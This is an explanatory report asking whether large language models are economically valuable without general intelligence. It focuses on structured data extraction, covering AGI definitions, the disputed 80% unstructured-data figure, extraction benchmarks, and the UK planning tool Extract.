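# Whether large language models are valuable without general intelligence

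## The claim that usefulness does not depend on intelligence

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text and other output in response to a prompt. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most people know them as chatbots, and many programmers now use them to write code. Models can also read a document and fill in a table from it, a clerical use that gets less attention.

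Letters, reports, scans and transcripts are unstructured text, meaning writing without fixed fields. A person who opens a letter of complaint can tell at once who is complaining, about which product and since when, but ordinary software treats the letter as a string of characters. Software can search, sort and add up only structured data, meaning values in named fields, so somebody has to read the letter and enter the name, product and date in the right fields. A schema is the list of fields wanted, with the type and description of each. Extraction is filling in the schema from a document, and the result is a record.

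In *Structured data extraction from unstructured content using LLM schemas*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gives the example of a schema for news articles with six fields: a person's name, the organisation they represent, their role, what the story reveals about them, the headline and the date. A model reads an article and returns one record for each person in it. The same schema works on other articles, and one more command loads the records into a database, so nobody has to type them in.

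Several writers hold that models already create large economic value, and that it makes little difference whether they reason like people. Judging that claim requires knowing what the models supposedly lack.

### Two meanings of general intelligence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for decision-makers, treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. Some definitions are about the mind and others about the labour market.

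The cognitive definitions start from how a system copes with novelty. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency": how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. On this view, a high test score proves little by itself. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's argument that developers can give a system skill through enough training data without giving it any general ability to reason. A chess program, the classic example, beats every human at chess but cannot learn draughts.

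Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make the cognitive idea measurable. They count a system as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its mental skills. They score systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The systems they tested in 2025 did well on knowledge but badly on some basic abilities, above all storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, calls this profile "jagged" and concludes that those systems did not meet the definition, because it requires parity across the whole range of skills.

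*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions of general intelligence, several of them because human cognition is not general either, and points out that Chollet concedes this. In this report, general intelligence in the cognitive sense means roughly the ability to handle new kinds of problem across many domains about as well as a person.

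The economic definitions judge a system by the work people would pay it to do, regardless of how it works. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes an earlier definition, from 1997, that combines the two kinds of definition. It requires a system to reason with general knowledge and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

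OpenAI has kept the charter's wording, but it later had commercial reasons to want something more precise. Its agreement with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had arrived, which, as Willison notes in a history of the clause, is awkward if nobody can say when it has. The Decoder, a news site, relays a report that the two companies agreed on a financial test, which required systems able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. In April 2026, according to the blog Tech Trenches, they amended the deal so that AGI would no longer release OpenAI from its revenue-sharing payments.

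There is some merit in treating "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a purely commercial term. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a scientific concept that refers to nothing real, because researchers now break intelligence down into separate capabilities. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), a post on the blog 4gravitons, mostly agrees but argues that AGI still makes sense as a product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category either, but people know what one is, and word processors changed secretaries' work without doing all of it.

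The meaning of the claim depends on how general intelligence is defined. Under the economic definition, it is close to a truism. A system that does one sort of paid work well and most others badly is useful but is not AGI, and ordinary machines such as combine harvesters also fit that description. Under the $100 billion test, the claim becomes a contradiction for a sufficiently profitable system, which would count as AGI by contract. The claim can be tested only under the cognitive definition, where it means that a good deal of paid work never requires handling a new kind of problem.

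### How the argument took shape

Chollet made the simplest version of this claim. In remarks that Willison (2024) reposted that February, Chollet called models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" and said they memorise and interpolate between what they have memorised. Models can still be "tremendously useful" to anyone who wants to automate a known task that matches the training data. "You don't need intelligence to achieve usefulness", Chollet wrote, as long as the scenarios are known and fixed.

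That proviso matters because in extraction the schema is fixed but the documents vary. A new supplier's invoice may have an odd layout, or a contract may contain a clause that no earlier contract had. If Chollet is right, a model should do well on common types of documents and worse as documents become more unusual. The argument does not specify how unusual is too unusual, so this has to be measured.

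Five months later the blogger ashishb, in *LLMs: great for business but bad business* (2024), applied the idea to companies. He argues that the "true value proposition" of models is converting material from websites and documents into structured information with reasonably high accuracy, but that the real profit lies in the products other firms build on top. Models can therefore be valuable even if the companies selling them are not a good investment. If several vendors offer similar extraction at similar quality, competition would probably pass most of the gain to their customers.

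Willison made the strongest commercial claim of the three in a 2025 post, having "suspected for a while" that turning unstructured content into structured data is the single most commercially valuable application of models. This is a practitioner's hunch, offered without revenue figures in a post that announces a new extraction feature in Willison's own software. Willison notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had all built some form of structured output into their products, which is at least a sign that customers wanted it. Willison also warns that reliability never reaches 100%, but reports that the best models rarely made mistakes.

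Another post from 2025, *Structuring unstructured data is a correct use of AI*, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It sets three conditions: the job can finish, the output has ready users, and the tool makes no decisions. A backlog of old planning documents, like those the British government's tool Extract turns into data, fits these conditions well. If a job can finish, people can budget for it and check all of the output at the end. Ready users matter because a table that nobody opens is worth nothing. If the tool makes no decisions, a person has a chance to catch a wrong value before it does harm. Many commercial uses fail at least one of these conditions. For example, a system that reads insurance claims and pays them automatically makes decisions, and its job never finishes.

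The programmer Stephen Diehl is more sceptical. In *Word Calculators are Useful, but they're not Smart*, Diehl compares models to pocket calculators, which do arithmetic without understanding number theory. Diehl grants them "enormous genuine utility" but asks readers not to "conflate economic utility with intelligence". Diehl sees their value in generating acceptable prose for jobs that consist largely of producing it, and also holds that models cannot distinguish truth from falsehood. If that is right, extraction can still be useful, but only where something other than the model catches the errors.

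The economist Brad DeLong accepts that models are useful but is sceptical that they will soon have a large economic effect. *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* (DeLong, 2025) describes them as natural-language portals to structured and unstructured data, and puts them in the same class as the spreadsheet. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had treated an effect on the scale of the microprocessor as the disappointing outcome and superintelligence as the exciting one, a view DeLong calls crazy. DeLong expects a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run, but notes that even a modest effect on the whole economy is a large sum of money.

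DeLong also complains that models cannot reliably pull the author-date references out of an article and build a complete, correct reference list from them. This bears directly on the extraction case, because the task is extraction with a simple schema and a tidy document. The complaint dates from mid-2025 and concerns one economist's experience, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show that a system that writes fluent essays can still fail at a task that looks purely clerical.

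### The premises and the two conclusions

Together, these writers' claims form an argument with four premises. None of the writers states it in this form, and Diehl and DeLong would not agree with all of it.

1. Text holds a lot of economic value that ordinary software cannot reach.
2. Getting that value out takes no human-like reasoning.
3. Models can do the job cheaply.
4. People or programs can find and fix the errors that models make, for less than the records are worth.

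The weak conclusion is that models create some real value now, whether or not they are generally intelligent. The strong conclusion is that they will soon have large effects on the economy, again without general intelligence. Writers easily slide from the weak version to the strong one. The weak conclusion requires the premises to hold only in some offices for some documents, while the strong one requires them to hold across a large share of the economy's paperwork. The strong conclusion also requires a premise not listed, that firms turn the hours they save into more output or lower costs. DeLong accepts the weak conclusion and denies the strong one without contradiction.

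The premise about reasoning is that extraction does not require general intelligence. This is a claim about the task rather than the model, so it could be true even if the model had general intelligence. Models have become much better at reasoning since the early versions of the argument appeared, and some people now think general intelligence has arrived. Whether it has depends on the definition, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues, so the description of models as "not intelligent" is disputed.

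The premise also leaves out some human work. In *Structure, Models and Meaning* (2005), the analyst Seth Grimes objected to the word "unstructured", since text has grammar, a letter has a salutation and a signature, and an insurance claim form has fields. He argued that most of this material lacks a model in the older sense of the word, a decision about which entities matter, and that this decision depends on the business. An insurer and a hospital would want different facts from the same accident report. So a language model may be able to fill in a schema without deep understanding partly because a person who understood the business has already chosen the fields. This doesn't undermine the weak conclusion, but it limits how far the saving can spread, because somebody has to write a good schema for each new purpose.

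The premise about errors is probably the weakest. One of DeLong's readers, a college teacher, had Adobe Acrobat summarise a paper the teacher had written, which ran to just under eight pages. The summary was mostly good but got one key idea wrong. The teacher could spot the mistake only because the paper was their own. Anyone else would have had to read the whole paper, and the summary would have saved no time. Records are easier to check than summaries, because a reviewer can compare a single date with a single line of the source. But a wrong date in a date field still passes every check on format. *Achieving Early Wins in Generative AI* (Sudalaimuthu, 2025), a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, recommends extraction as a quick route to returns but warns of output that is correct in structure and wrong in meaning.

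### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

To support the premise that text holds a great deal of untapped value, writers usually cite the claim that 80% of business data is unstructured. That figure has circulated for more than 25 years and is poorly sourced.

The earliest source anyone has produced is a Merrill Lynch report of November 1998 on "enterprise information portals", a kind of company-wide search page. The report put the share at the vast majority of an organisation's data and added that "some estimates run as high as 80%". The 80% was therefore the top of a range of other people's estimates, which the bank did not attribute. The trade magazine destinationCRM later said, in *Enterprise Information Portals*, that the report's findings rested on no primary market research. The magazine was discussing a sales forecast in the report, not the 80% figure, but its remark gives some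 reason to doubt the report's other numbers.

*Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend* gives a rival account. In it, John Mancini, a former president of the information management association AIIM, describes looking for the source and finding only an attribution to a 1998 report by the accountants Coopers & Lybrand. AIIM's archives had no copy. Mancini offered a free AIIM membership to anyone who could produce the report, but nobody claimed it.

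A few people have used surveys to get a better estimate. *Unstructured Data* (2007), from the research and training firm TDWI, reports an internet survey from late 2006 in which respondents classified 47% of their organisations' data as structured, 31% as unstructured and 22% as semi-structured, a category for things like web feeds that mix fields with prose. Counting all the semi-structured data as unstructured still gives only 53%. The respondents were data management professionals, who deal mostly with databases, and TDWI's research manager, Philip Russom, admitted that this probably lowered the unstructured share. Mancini later asked 500 senior executives for their best guess and got an average of 63%.

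| Source | Unstructured share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 1998 | up to 80% | unnamed estimates |
| TDWI, late 2006 | 31%, or 53% with semi-structured data | guesses by data professionals |
| Mancini | 63% | guesses by 500 executives |

All of these are opinions, since nobody in any of the surveys counted files. Grimes called the 80% claim plausible in 2005 and tried to trace it in 2008. The consultant Jack Vinson (2008), in *How much structure do you carry*, read the result as "more-or-less correct". The evidence seems to support "more than half", but not the often-repeated figure of 80%.

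The figure for unstructured data has spread despite this. Sudalaimuthu writes that surveys put the share above 80%, citing a 2021 article from MIT's business school. Jayaraman (2025), in *The Great Data Awakening*, cites "an MIT study" for the claim that 80 to 90% of the *world's* data is unstructured. This is quite possibly the same article, now described as a study. The figure was originally an upper limit for one organisation's data and is now given as a minimum for the world's.

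Even if the claim that 80% of data is unstructured were well supported, it would not be enough to support the argument. The figure usually comes without a unit. If it refers to storage space, video and images account for a great deal of it, and better reading of text does not help with those. More importantly, the volume of unstructured data does not show how valuable it is, since it includes material of little use, such as emails about lunch.

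TDWI's survey contains more relevant figures that are rarely quoted. Of the data that reached companies' data warehouses and reporting systems, 77% was structured, 14% semi-structured and less than 10% unstructured. Respondents thought 31% of their organisations' data was unstructured, which suggests that firms were leaving most of their text unused. Reading it may have cost too much, in which case a cheaper way to read it would be valuable. Or the text may not have been worth reading, in which case a cheaper way to read it would produce tables that nobody wants. The argument depends on the first explanation, but the 80% figure is consistent with both.

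### A precedent from eBay

Better evidence that a system can be useful without being intelligent predates current models. In 2014 eBay introduced its own machine translation system, at first mainly for English and Spanish, to help buyers in Latin America find goods from sellers in the United States. The system, which nobody considered generally intelligent, replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator for item titles such as "Diamond-Cut Stackable Thin Wedding Ring".

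In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu used eBay's records to find that the new translation system raised exports on the platform by 10.9%. MIT News (2019), in *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, reports that the effect grew by 1.06% for each additional word in an item's title, as one would expect if better translation caused the increase, since a bad translator has more to get wrong in a long title. Brynjolfsson compared the overall effect on trade in these goods to making the world 26% smaller.

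The improvement behind this was modest. Three experts judged whether each translated title was acceptable, and the share that passed rose from 82% to 90%. Trade went up even though one title in ten was still unacceptable. This is encouraging for the argument about extraction, because it shows that a narrow language tool can have a measurable economic effect while making plenty of mistakes. It helps that a bad title on a marketplace does fairly little harm, since a buyer will most likely just scroll past it, whereas a wrong figure in a payment record does more.

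The study also measures trade on only one platform, and some of the extra sales may have come at the expense of other shops, so 10.9% is not an estimate of the economy's overall gain. Brynjolfsson himself warned against generalising. eBay had to change almost nothing else to benefit from better titles, because the listings, buyers and payment system were already there. In most cases, he said, firms have to redesign their processes and retrain people before they benefit from machine learning, and productivity may fall while they do it.

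## How a model turns a document into a record

Suppose a homeowner sends an insurer a one-page letter dated 9 March 2026. The homeowner writes that a pipe burst upstairs on 3 March and the water ruined a carpet (£600), a ceiling (£900) and a wardrobe (£350). The letter has the policy number, HX-20417, at the top but does not include the age of the house.

The insurer wants the same few facts from every letter like this, so somebody there writes a schema once and uses it for all of them. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, describe a realistic schema for insurance claims, with blocks for the claim, the policy, the insured property and the incident. A much shorter version could look like this:

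| Field | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| policy_number | text | Copy exactly, including letters |
| incident_date | date | Day of the damage, not of the letter |
| incident_type | fire, theft, storm, escape of water or other | Main cause of the damage |
| year_built | whole number or null | Null if the letter does not state it |
| damaged_items | list; each entry has an item (text) and a cost (number) | One entry per item, cost in pounds |

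"Null" is the database term for a deliberately empty value. The correct record for the letter, written in the common data format JSON, is:

```json
{
  "policy_number": "HX-20417",
  "incident_date": "2026-03-03",
  "incident_type": "escape of water",
  "year_built": null,
  "damaged_items": [
    {"item": "carpet", "cost": 600},
    {"item": "ceiling", "cost": 900},
    {"item": "wardrobe", "cost": 350}
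  ]
}
```

### From the page to the record

The page first has to reach the model in a usable form. A PDF made on a computer usually contains its own text, which software can copy out. A scan is only a picture, so either an optical character recognition (OCR) program turns it into text, or a model that accepts images reads it directly. Errors can arise before the model processes the page. Some scanners add an invisible layer of OCR text to the PDF, and *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this layer may contain a letter O where the page shows a zero. A system that relies on the hidden text will then get a policy number wrong even though it is legible on the page.

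The insurer's software then sends the model a prompt containing the document, the schema and a short instruction. The descriptions in the schema matter a good deal, because without the note on incident_date, 9 March would be a reasonable answer. In an exercise on the University of Maryland course page *Structured data generation and extraction*, students extract disaster declaration requests from a daily briefing by FEMA, the US emergency agency. The exercise's schema includes the hint that the current year is 2025.

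After the model writes its answer, ordinary software checks that every field is present, that the date is a date, and that each cost is a number. These checks take little computation and would catch "six hundred" in a number field, but not a wrong number.

Empty fields also cause errors. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes omission, where a model leaves out a value that the document contains, from hallucination, where it supplies a value that the document does not contain. If the document didn't give the year the house was built and a model put 1970, nobody could tell from the record alone that the model had made it up. In a different test, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an extractor from the company Datalab processed a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance programme, and copied the status of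 each claim into a neighbouring field that was blank on the page.

A good system also returns a pointer to the source of each value, giving the page number and ideally a box around the words, so that a reviewer can check the value without reading the whole document. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that pointers were much less accurate than values. Their best system scored 84.9% when it had to return the right value and the right page, but only 46.4% when it also had to mark the right words. Neither general-purpose models nor coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs code, looks at the result and tries again) returned pointers by default. In the later *ExtractBench Pro* test, which used different documents and required pointers, the best coding agent scored 72.2%. Calculated values are still difficult to trace, because a total that draws on three tables has no single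 source to point to.

### Why valid output can still be wrong

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. In constrained decoding, the provider turns the schema into rules about what may come next, and at each step the software blocks every token that would break them. For example, after the field name year_built, the model can continue only with a digit or the start of "null", and after incident_type, only with one of the five listed causes.

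In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new model using the method matched complex schemas 100% of the time in the company's own test, while an older model did so less than 40% of the time. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, so the method does not account for all of the improvement. Willison noted in 2025 that some providers instead showed the model the schema and relied on it to comply.

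The guarantee covers only the form of the output. In its *Structured Outputs* documentation, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required field or make up a value outside a fixed list. The blocking rules come from the schema alone and don't depend on the letter, so they allow either 600 or 6,000 as the cost of the carpet, since both are numbers. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues describe a meeting about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", for which a model returned "25 to 35", a valid output with the wrong lower bound.

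A careless schema can force an error. If the schema required a number for year_built and did not allow null, the model would have to invent a year to finish the record for the homeowner's letter.

The effect of constrained decoding on the quality of the values themselves is less clear. Ferguson and colleagues made 210 extraction attempts with the schema in the prompt, then repeated them with the providers' constrained modes. Although the method is meant to guarantee validity, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, in large part because providers refused complicated schemas. A schema for résumés worked in 26 of the 42 original attempts and in none of the repeats. Where providers accepted the schema, results were mixed. GPT-5's score on loan contracts fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.2's score on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

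Other tests are just as mixed. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), which used simple records such as orders and invoices, reports that one model rose from 0% to 75% under constraints and another fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. Singh and colleagues tested constraints on three models and found that field accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports the most favourable result. Constraints consistently helped once the prompt and output format were the same with and without them. The effect seems to depend on the model and on how the provider has built the feature, so a firm would have to measure it on its own documents.

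### What came before

Older systems used templates that programmers built by hand for each task. For the insurer, a programmer might write a rule that the policy number is whatever follows "Policy no." or appears in a certain rectangle near the top of the page. Such a rule works well on a standard form and costs almost nothing to run, but it fails on the homeowner's letter, where the number could be anywhere. Every new layout also needs a new rule.

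With a model, one schema can serve every layout. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single invoice schema for all vendors, however different their invoices look. A firm therefore does the set-up work once for each kind of document instead of once for each layout. That probably matters most for firms that receive only a few documents from each of many senders, because a template for each sender was rarely worth building.

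Writing the schema still takes work. To make that test, the researchers ran several systems over real documents and looked at the fields where the answers differed. If more than one answer was defensible, they treated the schema as the problem and rewrote the field's description, adding other names for the field, hints about where to look and warnings about similar values. They repeated this until the answers converged. Templates also have the advantage that their errors are easier to notice. When a layout changes, a template often returns nothing or obvious rubbish, whereas a model usually returns something plausible.

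### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose the model wrongly gives 9 March as the date of the damage in the homeowner's letter and leaves out the wardrobe. The correct record holds ten values, four in single fields and two for each of the three items. The model returns eight values, seven of them correct.

Field accuracy is the share of the expected values that are correct, here 7/10 or 70%.

Value F1 also takes account of how many values the system returned. With C correct values, M returned and G expected,

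F1 = 2C / (M + G) = (2 × 7) / (8 + 10) ≈ 78%.

F1 combines precision, the share of returned values that are correct (7/8), with recall, the share of expected values that the system found (7/10). Unlike field accuracy, it penalises extra values. If the model had got all ten values right but invented a fourth damaged item, field accuracy would be 100% and F1 would be 20/22, or 91%.

The error-free rate is the share of documents with no wrong values. If a second letter has only one damaged item, and so six expected values, and the model gets them all right, then field accuracy over the two letters is 13/16, or 81%, the average F1 is 89%, and the error-free rate is 50%.

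This system gets 89% of fields right, but half its records contain at least one error. The gap is often larger in practice, because a document can have many fields and one wrong value makes the whole record wrong. When Goh and Mueller had GPT-5 extract 56 categories of personal information, it got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the documents entirely right.

### What the tests found

In February 2026, Contextual AI published ExtractBench, by Ferguson and colleagues. It contains 35 PDFs of five kinds: loan contracts, research papers, résumés, sports results and the financial reports that US companies file with the stock market regulator. People spent 68 hours writing the answer key. The researchers gave each document to six leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

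The schema for the financial reports had 369 fields, and no model produced a valid output for any of the seven reports. Across all 35 documents, 103 of the 210 attempts failed to give a valid record. The model returned nothing in 41 cases and added a stray comma that strict software rejects in 31. Another 20 attempts exceeded Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per PDF, and in the remaining 11 the document or the answer was too long for the model. None of these failures was a misreading in the ordinary sense. Models could handle long documents if the answer was short. The loan contracts averaged 137 pages but needed only 13 fields, and the four models that could accept them got 81% to 87% of the fields right.

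Some systems soon overcame this barrier. In July, Zhang and colleagues at the company LlamaIndex published an unrelated benchmark, ExtractBench, with 370 documents of 67 types. Eighteen of these are bundles of tax papers with schemas of more than 1,300 fields. Several systems completed all 18, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Qwen3.6, a freely available Chinese model. Others still returned nothing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed even on a wage form with 152 fields.

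Length remained a problem for models that processed a document in a single pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 of 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. Most of the records it returned from the long documents were correct (83.7% precision), but it stopped long before the end and missed most of the records (26.5% recall). The best of the 14 systems scored 95.6% overall and 94.4% on long documents. Dropped records therefore seem to be an engineering fault that a better process can largely fix.

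Half of the 14 systems scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on receipts and invoices. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost about a cent a page on average over the whole test. The test included only 17 receipts and invoices, although the commercial case for extraction rests largely on everyday documents like these.

The top system, LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, is LlamaIndex's own product. It came first for accuracy and for both kinds of pointer, and it cost 8.1 cents a page. Codex scored 93.6% and cost 27.8 cents a page. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* says the company did not trust any single extractor's output, including its own. That offers some protection, but for the real documents, a value entered the provisional answer key when every system in a pool agreed on it, so a mistake they all made could count as correct. The better scores may therefore be slightly too high.

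The company's next test, *ExtractBench Pro*, published in November, avoids this problem. Coding agents wrote programs that generate data and then a document from it, so the correct answers are known before the document is made. The 100 documents total 2,622 pages and imitate documents such as fund reports, water-network audits and drilling logs. To make the test hard, the researchers tried each document on a group of extractors and made the easy documents harder, aiming for ones that few or none of the extractors got entirely right. None of the 18 systems in the main comparison extracted more than 61% of the documents without error.

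| System | Error-free rate | Value F1 | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 61% | 93.1% | 41.2¢ |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 96.3% | 95.2¢ |
| LlamaExtract, top tier | 56% | 92.7% | 36.6¢ |
| Datalab Accurate | 42% | 82.5% | 7.3¢ |
| LlamaExtract Agentic | 38% | 80.6% | 3.1¢ |
| LlamaExtract Cost Effective | 0% | 47.2% | 1.0¢ |

A few very large charts, each counted as one page, raise these costs. Claude Code averaged between 5.7 and 12.7 cents a page on the other kinds of document. For each of 91 documents, at least one of the 18 systems got everything right, but a firm could use this only if it knew which system was right for each document.

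Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 61% is not an estimate for ordinary office work. They did not measure how well people do on these documents, so nobody knows whether a careful clerk would do better than the models. In a small check on realism, six volunteers saw pairs of pages, one real and one synthetic, and picked out the real one 37.9% of the time. The researchers compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but the comparison is loose because the volunteers could abstain.

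Singh and colleagues report much lower scores on what look like easier tasks. They gave 21 models short Wikipedia passages, text from scanned pages and meeting transcripts. All the inputs were text, so the models did not have to process images or audio. Nearly every output had the right form, but the best field accuracy was 83.0% on the passages, 67.2% on the scanned pages and 23.7% on the meetings.

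Strict marking partly explains this. "USA" is marked wrong where the key has "United States", and so are correct items in a different order. One sample record from the test has six values, including a sentence explaining the answer. A model that got the other five right but worded the explanation differently would score 83%. If many records include a sentence like that, strict marking accounts for much of the ceiling on scores for the passages. The researchers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, ranks sixth.

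Answer keys also contain mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still had errors after people and a model had reviewed them. Goh and Mueller checked several older public tests, including ones on financial news, leases and personal information, and found many wrong or inconsistent answers in every one. Many apparent errors by the models were errors in the key. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, which sells software that detects such errors and so has an interest in finding them, but they published examples and released four cleaner tests.

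One of the four covers insurance claims. Five models each scored between 75.0% and 77.5% on fields and got 30% to 40% of claims entirely right, much worse than the results on invoices. The published figures fit a test of about 30 claims with four blocks of data each. If so, the best and worst models differ by only three blocks. Because there are so few claims and models of such different strength scored so closely, the scores probably reflect the test's schema and marking more than the models' ability.

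### Does extraction take reasoning?

The case for models as clerks assumes that extracting values from text takes no human-like reasoning. Singh and colleagues share this view. They switched off the models' reasoning wherever they could because they considered extraction closer to looking something up than to solving a problem. The errors in *ExtractBench Pro* can be used to check this assumption, because the paper describes what went wrong in individual cases.

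Some failures were misreadings. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, misread a month code in a scanned claim for library funding, and in the July test Codex garbled e-mail addresses on a poor scan of a bankruptcy file. Other failures were omissions. Luna returned 91 of the 1,277 test results in a patient's record, with a note that it had included only the first weekly report. Datalab's service rejected two charts because they were more than 7,200 pixels wide. More accurate reading, more complete output and higher size limits would fix all of these failures, so none of them is evidence against the premise.

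Other failures come from missing or misapplying a document's rules. One synthetic fund report lists the same holding in four tables, with different values. Under a note on page 2, an amendment marked "restatement" replaces all earlier tables, and a ticked box on page 30 marks the last amendment as a restatement. The correct value is therefore 164,865, on page 32. A system that reads every digit correctly but misses the note could return 181,170 from page 5, and the same mistake can make 308 of the document's 3,986 values wrong. In a set of election papers, short ballots count towards the district total but not towards the valid ballots. GPT-6.1 Sol overstated the valid count in every district, by between 1,816 and 2,573 ballots. On a betting account, it was off by exactly one on 29 of 58 lines, which suggests it used decimal odds where the document required odds to one.

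Diagrams can require the same sort of work. In a water audit, a drawing shows which valves connect a zone to which district, and a separate log records that a crew later opened one valve and closed another. To count a district's customers, a system must trace the pipes, apply the changes in the log, and add up accounts from a separate table. A system that ignores the log reports 628 customers instead of 679.

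Zhang and colleagues do not count errors by cause, and many of the failures they describe come from weaker models or models on low settings. The paper's scores by document type are more informative about the best systems.

| Main difficulty | Documents | Values per document | Error-free, Opus 5.5 | Error-free, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules stated in the document | 22 | about 5,500 | 36% | 27% |
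| Terms with a special meaning | 14 | about 1,090 | 71% | 64% |
| Totals with conditions | 12 | about 34 | 33% | 67% |
| Diagrams of connections | 20 | about 117 | 90% | 80% |
| Charts and maps | 25 | about 54 | 80% | 64% |
| Very long single pages | 7 | about 500 | 14% | 57% |

The low rates on documents with rules prove little by themselves. Each document has some 5,500 values, so a system can get more than 97% of them right, as both of these did, and still rarely produce a perfect record. The totals with conditions are better evidence. Each of these documents requires only about 34 values, so length does not explain why Opus 5.5 made at least one error in two thirds of them. Its F1 on them was 61%, far below its scores on charts and on diagrams, where it did best even though tracing diagrams looks like the harder skill. In one example, a broadcaster's weekly total must leave out inactive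 programmes and cap the points for each slot. Missing the cap on a single row makes 21 of the document's 35 values wrong.

The researchers also ran three models at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before answering. Going from low to extra high raised the error-free rate of GPT-6.1 Terra from 11% to 55%, that of GPT-6.1 Sol from 13% to 48% and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 32% to 64%, slightly above the best result in the main comparison. Terra's cost rose from 2.6 to 12.3 cents a page. More effort also gives a model more time to reread the page and check for missing rows, so not all of the gain comes from applying rules better. Still, extra reasoning should not help this much if the task requires none.

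The premise therefore needs narrowing. Copying a printed value into a well-described field takes little reasoning, and the results on invoices suggest that many systems can already do this well and cheaply. A value that depends on a document's own definitions, amendments or exclusions takes several steps of reasoning, and one wrong step can cause errors in dozens of fields. Such reasoning is still far from general intelligence, since the rules are written in the document and the system only has to find and follow them. How much this limits the use of models depends on how much real paperwork requires such reasoning. Zhang and colleagues believe that a good deal of it does, particularly in engineering and planning, but they give no figure.

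## What extraction has saved where it has been measured

Benchmark scores measure how often a model fills in a record correctly, not how much work it saves an office. Somebody still has to check the record, fix any errors and sometimes start again, and few people have timed the whole job. The most useful figures come from English planning departments and medical researchers, because both already filled in such records by hand, which gave them a baseline.

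### Planning records in England

The British government's tool Extract turns three kinds of planning document into data. Conservation area documents describe districts whose character a council protects. Article 4 directions withdraw the usual right to make certain changes to a property without planning permission, and tree preservation orders protect particular trees. For each document, the council wants a record of the title, dates and other details, with the boundary or trees plotted on a modern digital map.

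The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built Extract with the housing ministry, MHCLG, and evaluated it. i.AI's *Extract evaluation* (2026) estimates that England has 190,000 to 240,000 of these documents and that only 20–25% of them are on the ministry's national data platform. An officer using existing tools takes 15 minutes to 2 hours to make a digital record. Extract drafts one in two minutes on average, and the officer then checks the draft against the original and corrects it.

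To measure accuracy, i.AI ran Extract on 413 documents for which councils already had hand-made records. A draft counted as good if its map would need only minor edits. A drafted area had to overlap with the hand-drawn one by at least 80%. For a tree preservation order, at least 80% of the trees and zones had to be close to the right place, which for a single tree meant within 10 metres. i.AI ran all the documents three times because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

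| Document type | Documents tested | Expected share of good drafts | Good on all three runs | Poor on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | 81–89% | 79% | 12% |
| Article 4 directions | 80 | 40–58% | 39% | 42% |
| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 58–72% | 56% | 26% |
| All | 413 | 59–72% | 64% | 22% |

The bottom row combines an estimate for all of England's documents (59–72%) with results from the test set (64% and 22%). Most of England's documents are tree preservation orders, but half of the test set is conservation areas, which make up only about one in twenty of the country's documents and are mostly on the platform already. The figures for tree preservation orders are therefore probably the better guide to the documents still to be added. Running Extract again helps only with the 14% of documents that came out well on some runs and badly on others.

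Extract is weakest at working out which place a map shows. It searches for named landmarks, so it does less well with faded maps, rural areas and places that have changed a lot. One order from Stoke-on-Trent has a map with no road names or addresses, and Extract could not identify the location.

Extract did better than the councils' records on dates. For tree preservation orders, it gave the correct date of making in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the manual records. For the date of confirmation, when an order becomes permanent, the figures were 74% and 59%. About a quarter of the documents contained no confirmation date, so Extract found nearly all the dates that existed. Council staff rarely recorded a wrong date of making, but they left the field empty in 27% of cases where the document had one. Extract's typical mistake was to pick another date from the page when the right one was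 missing, and this was rare. No estimate of time saved takes account of these more complete records.

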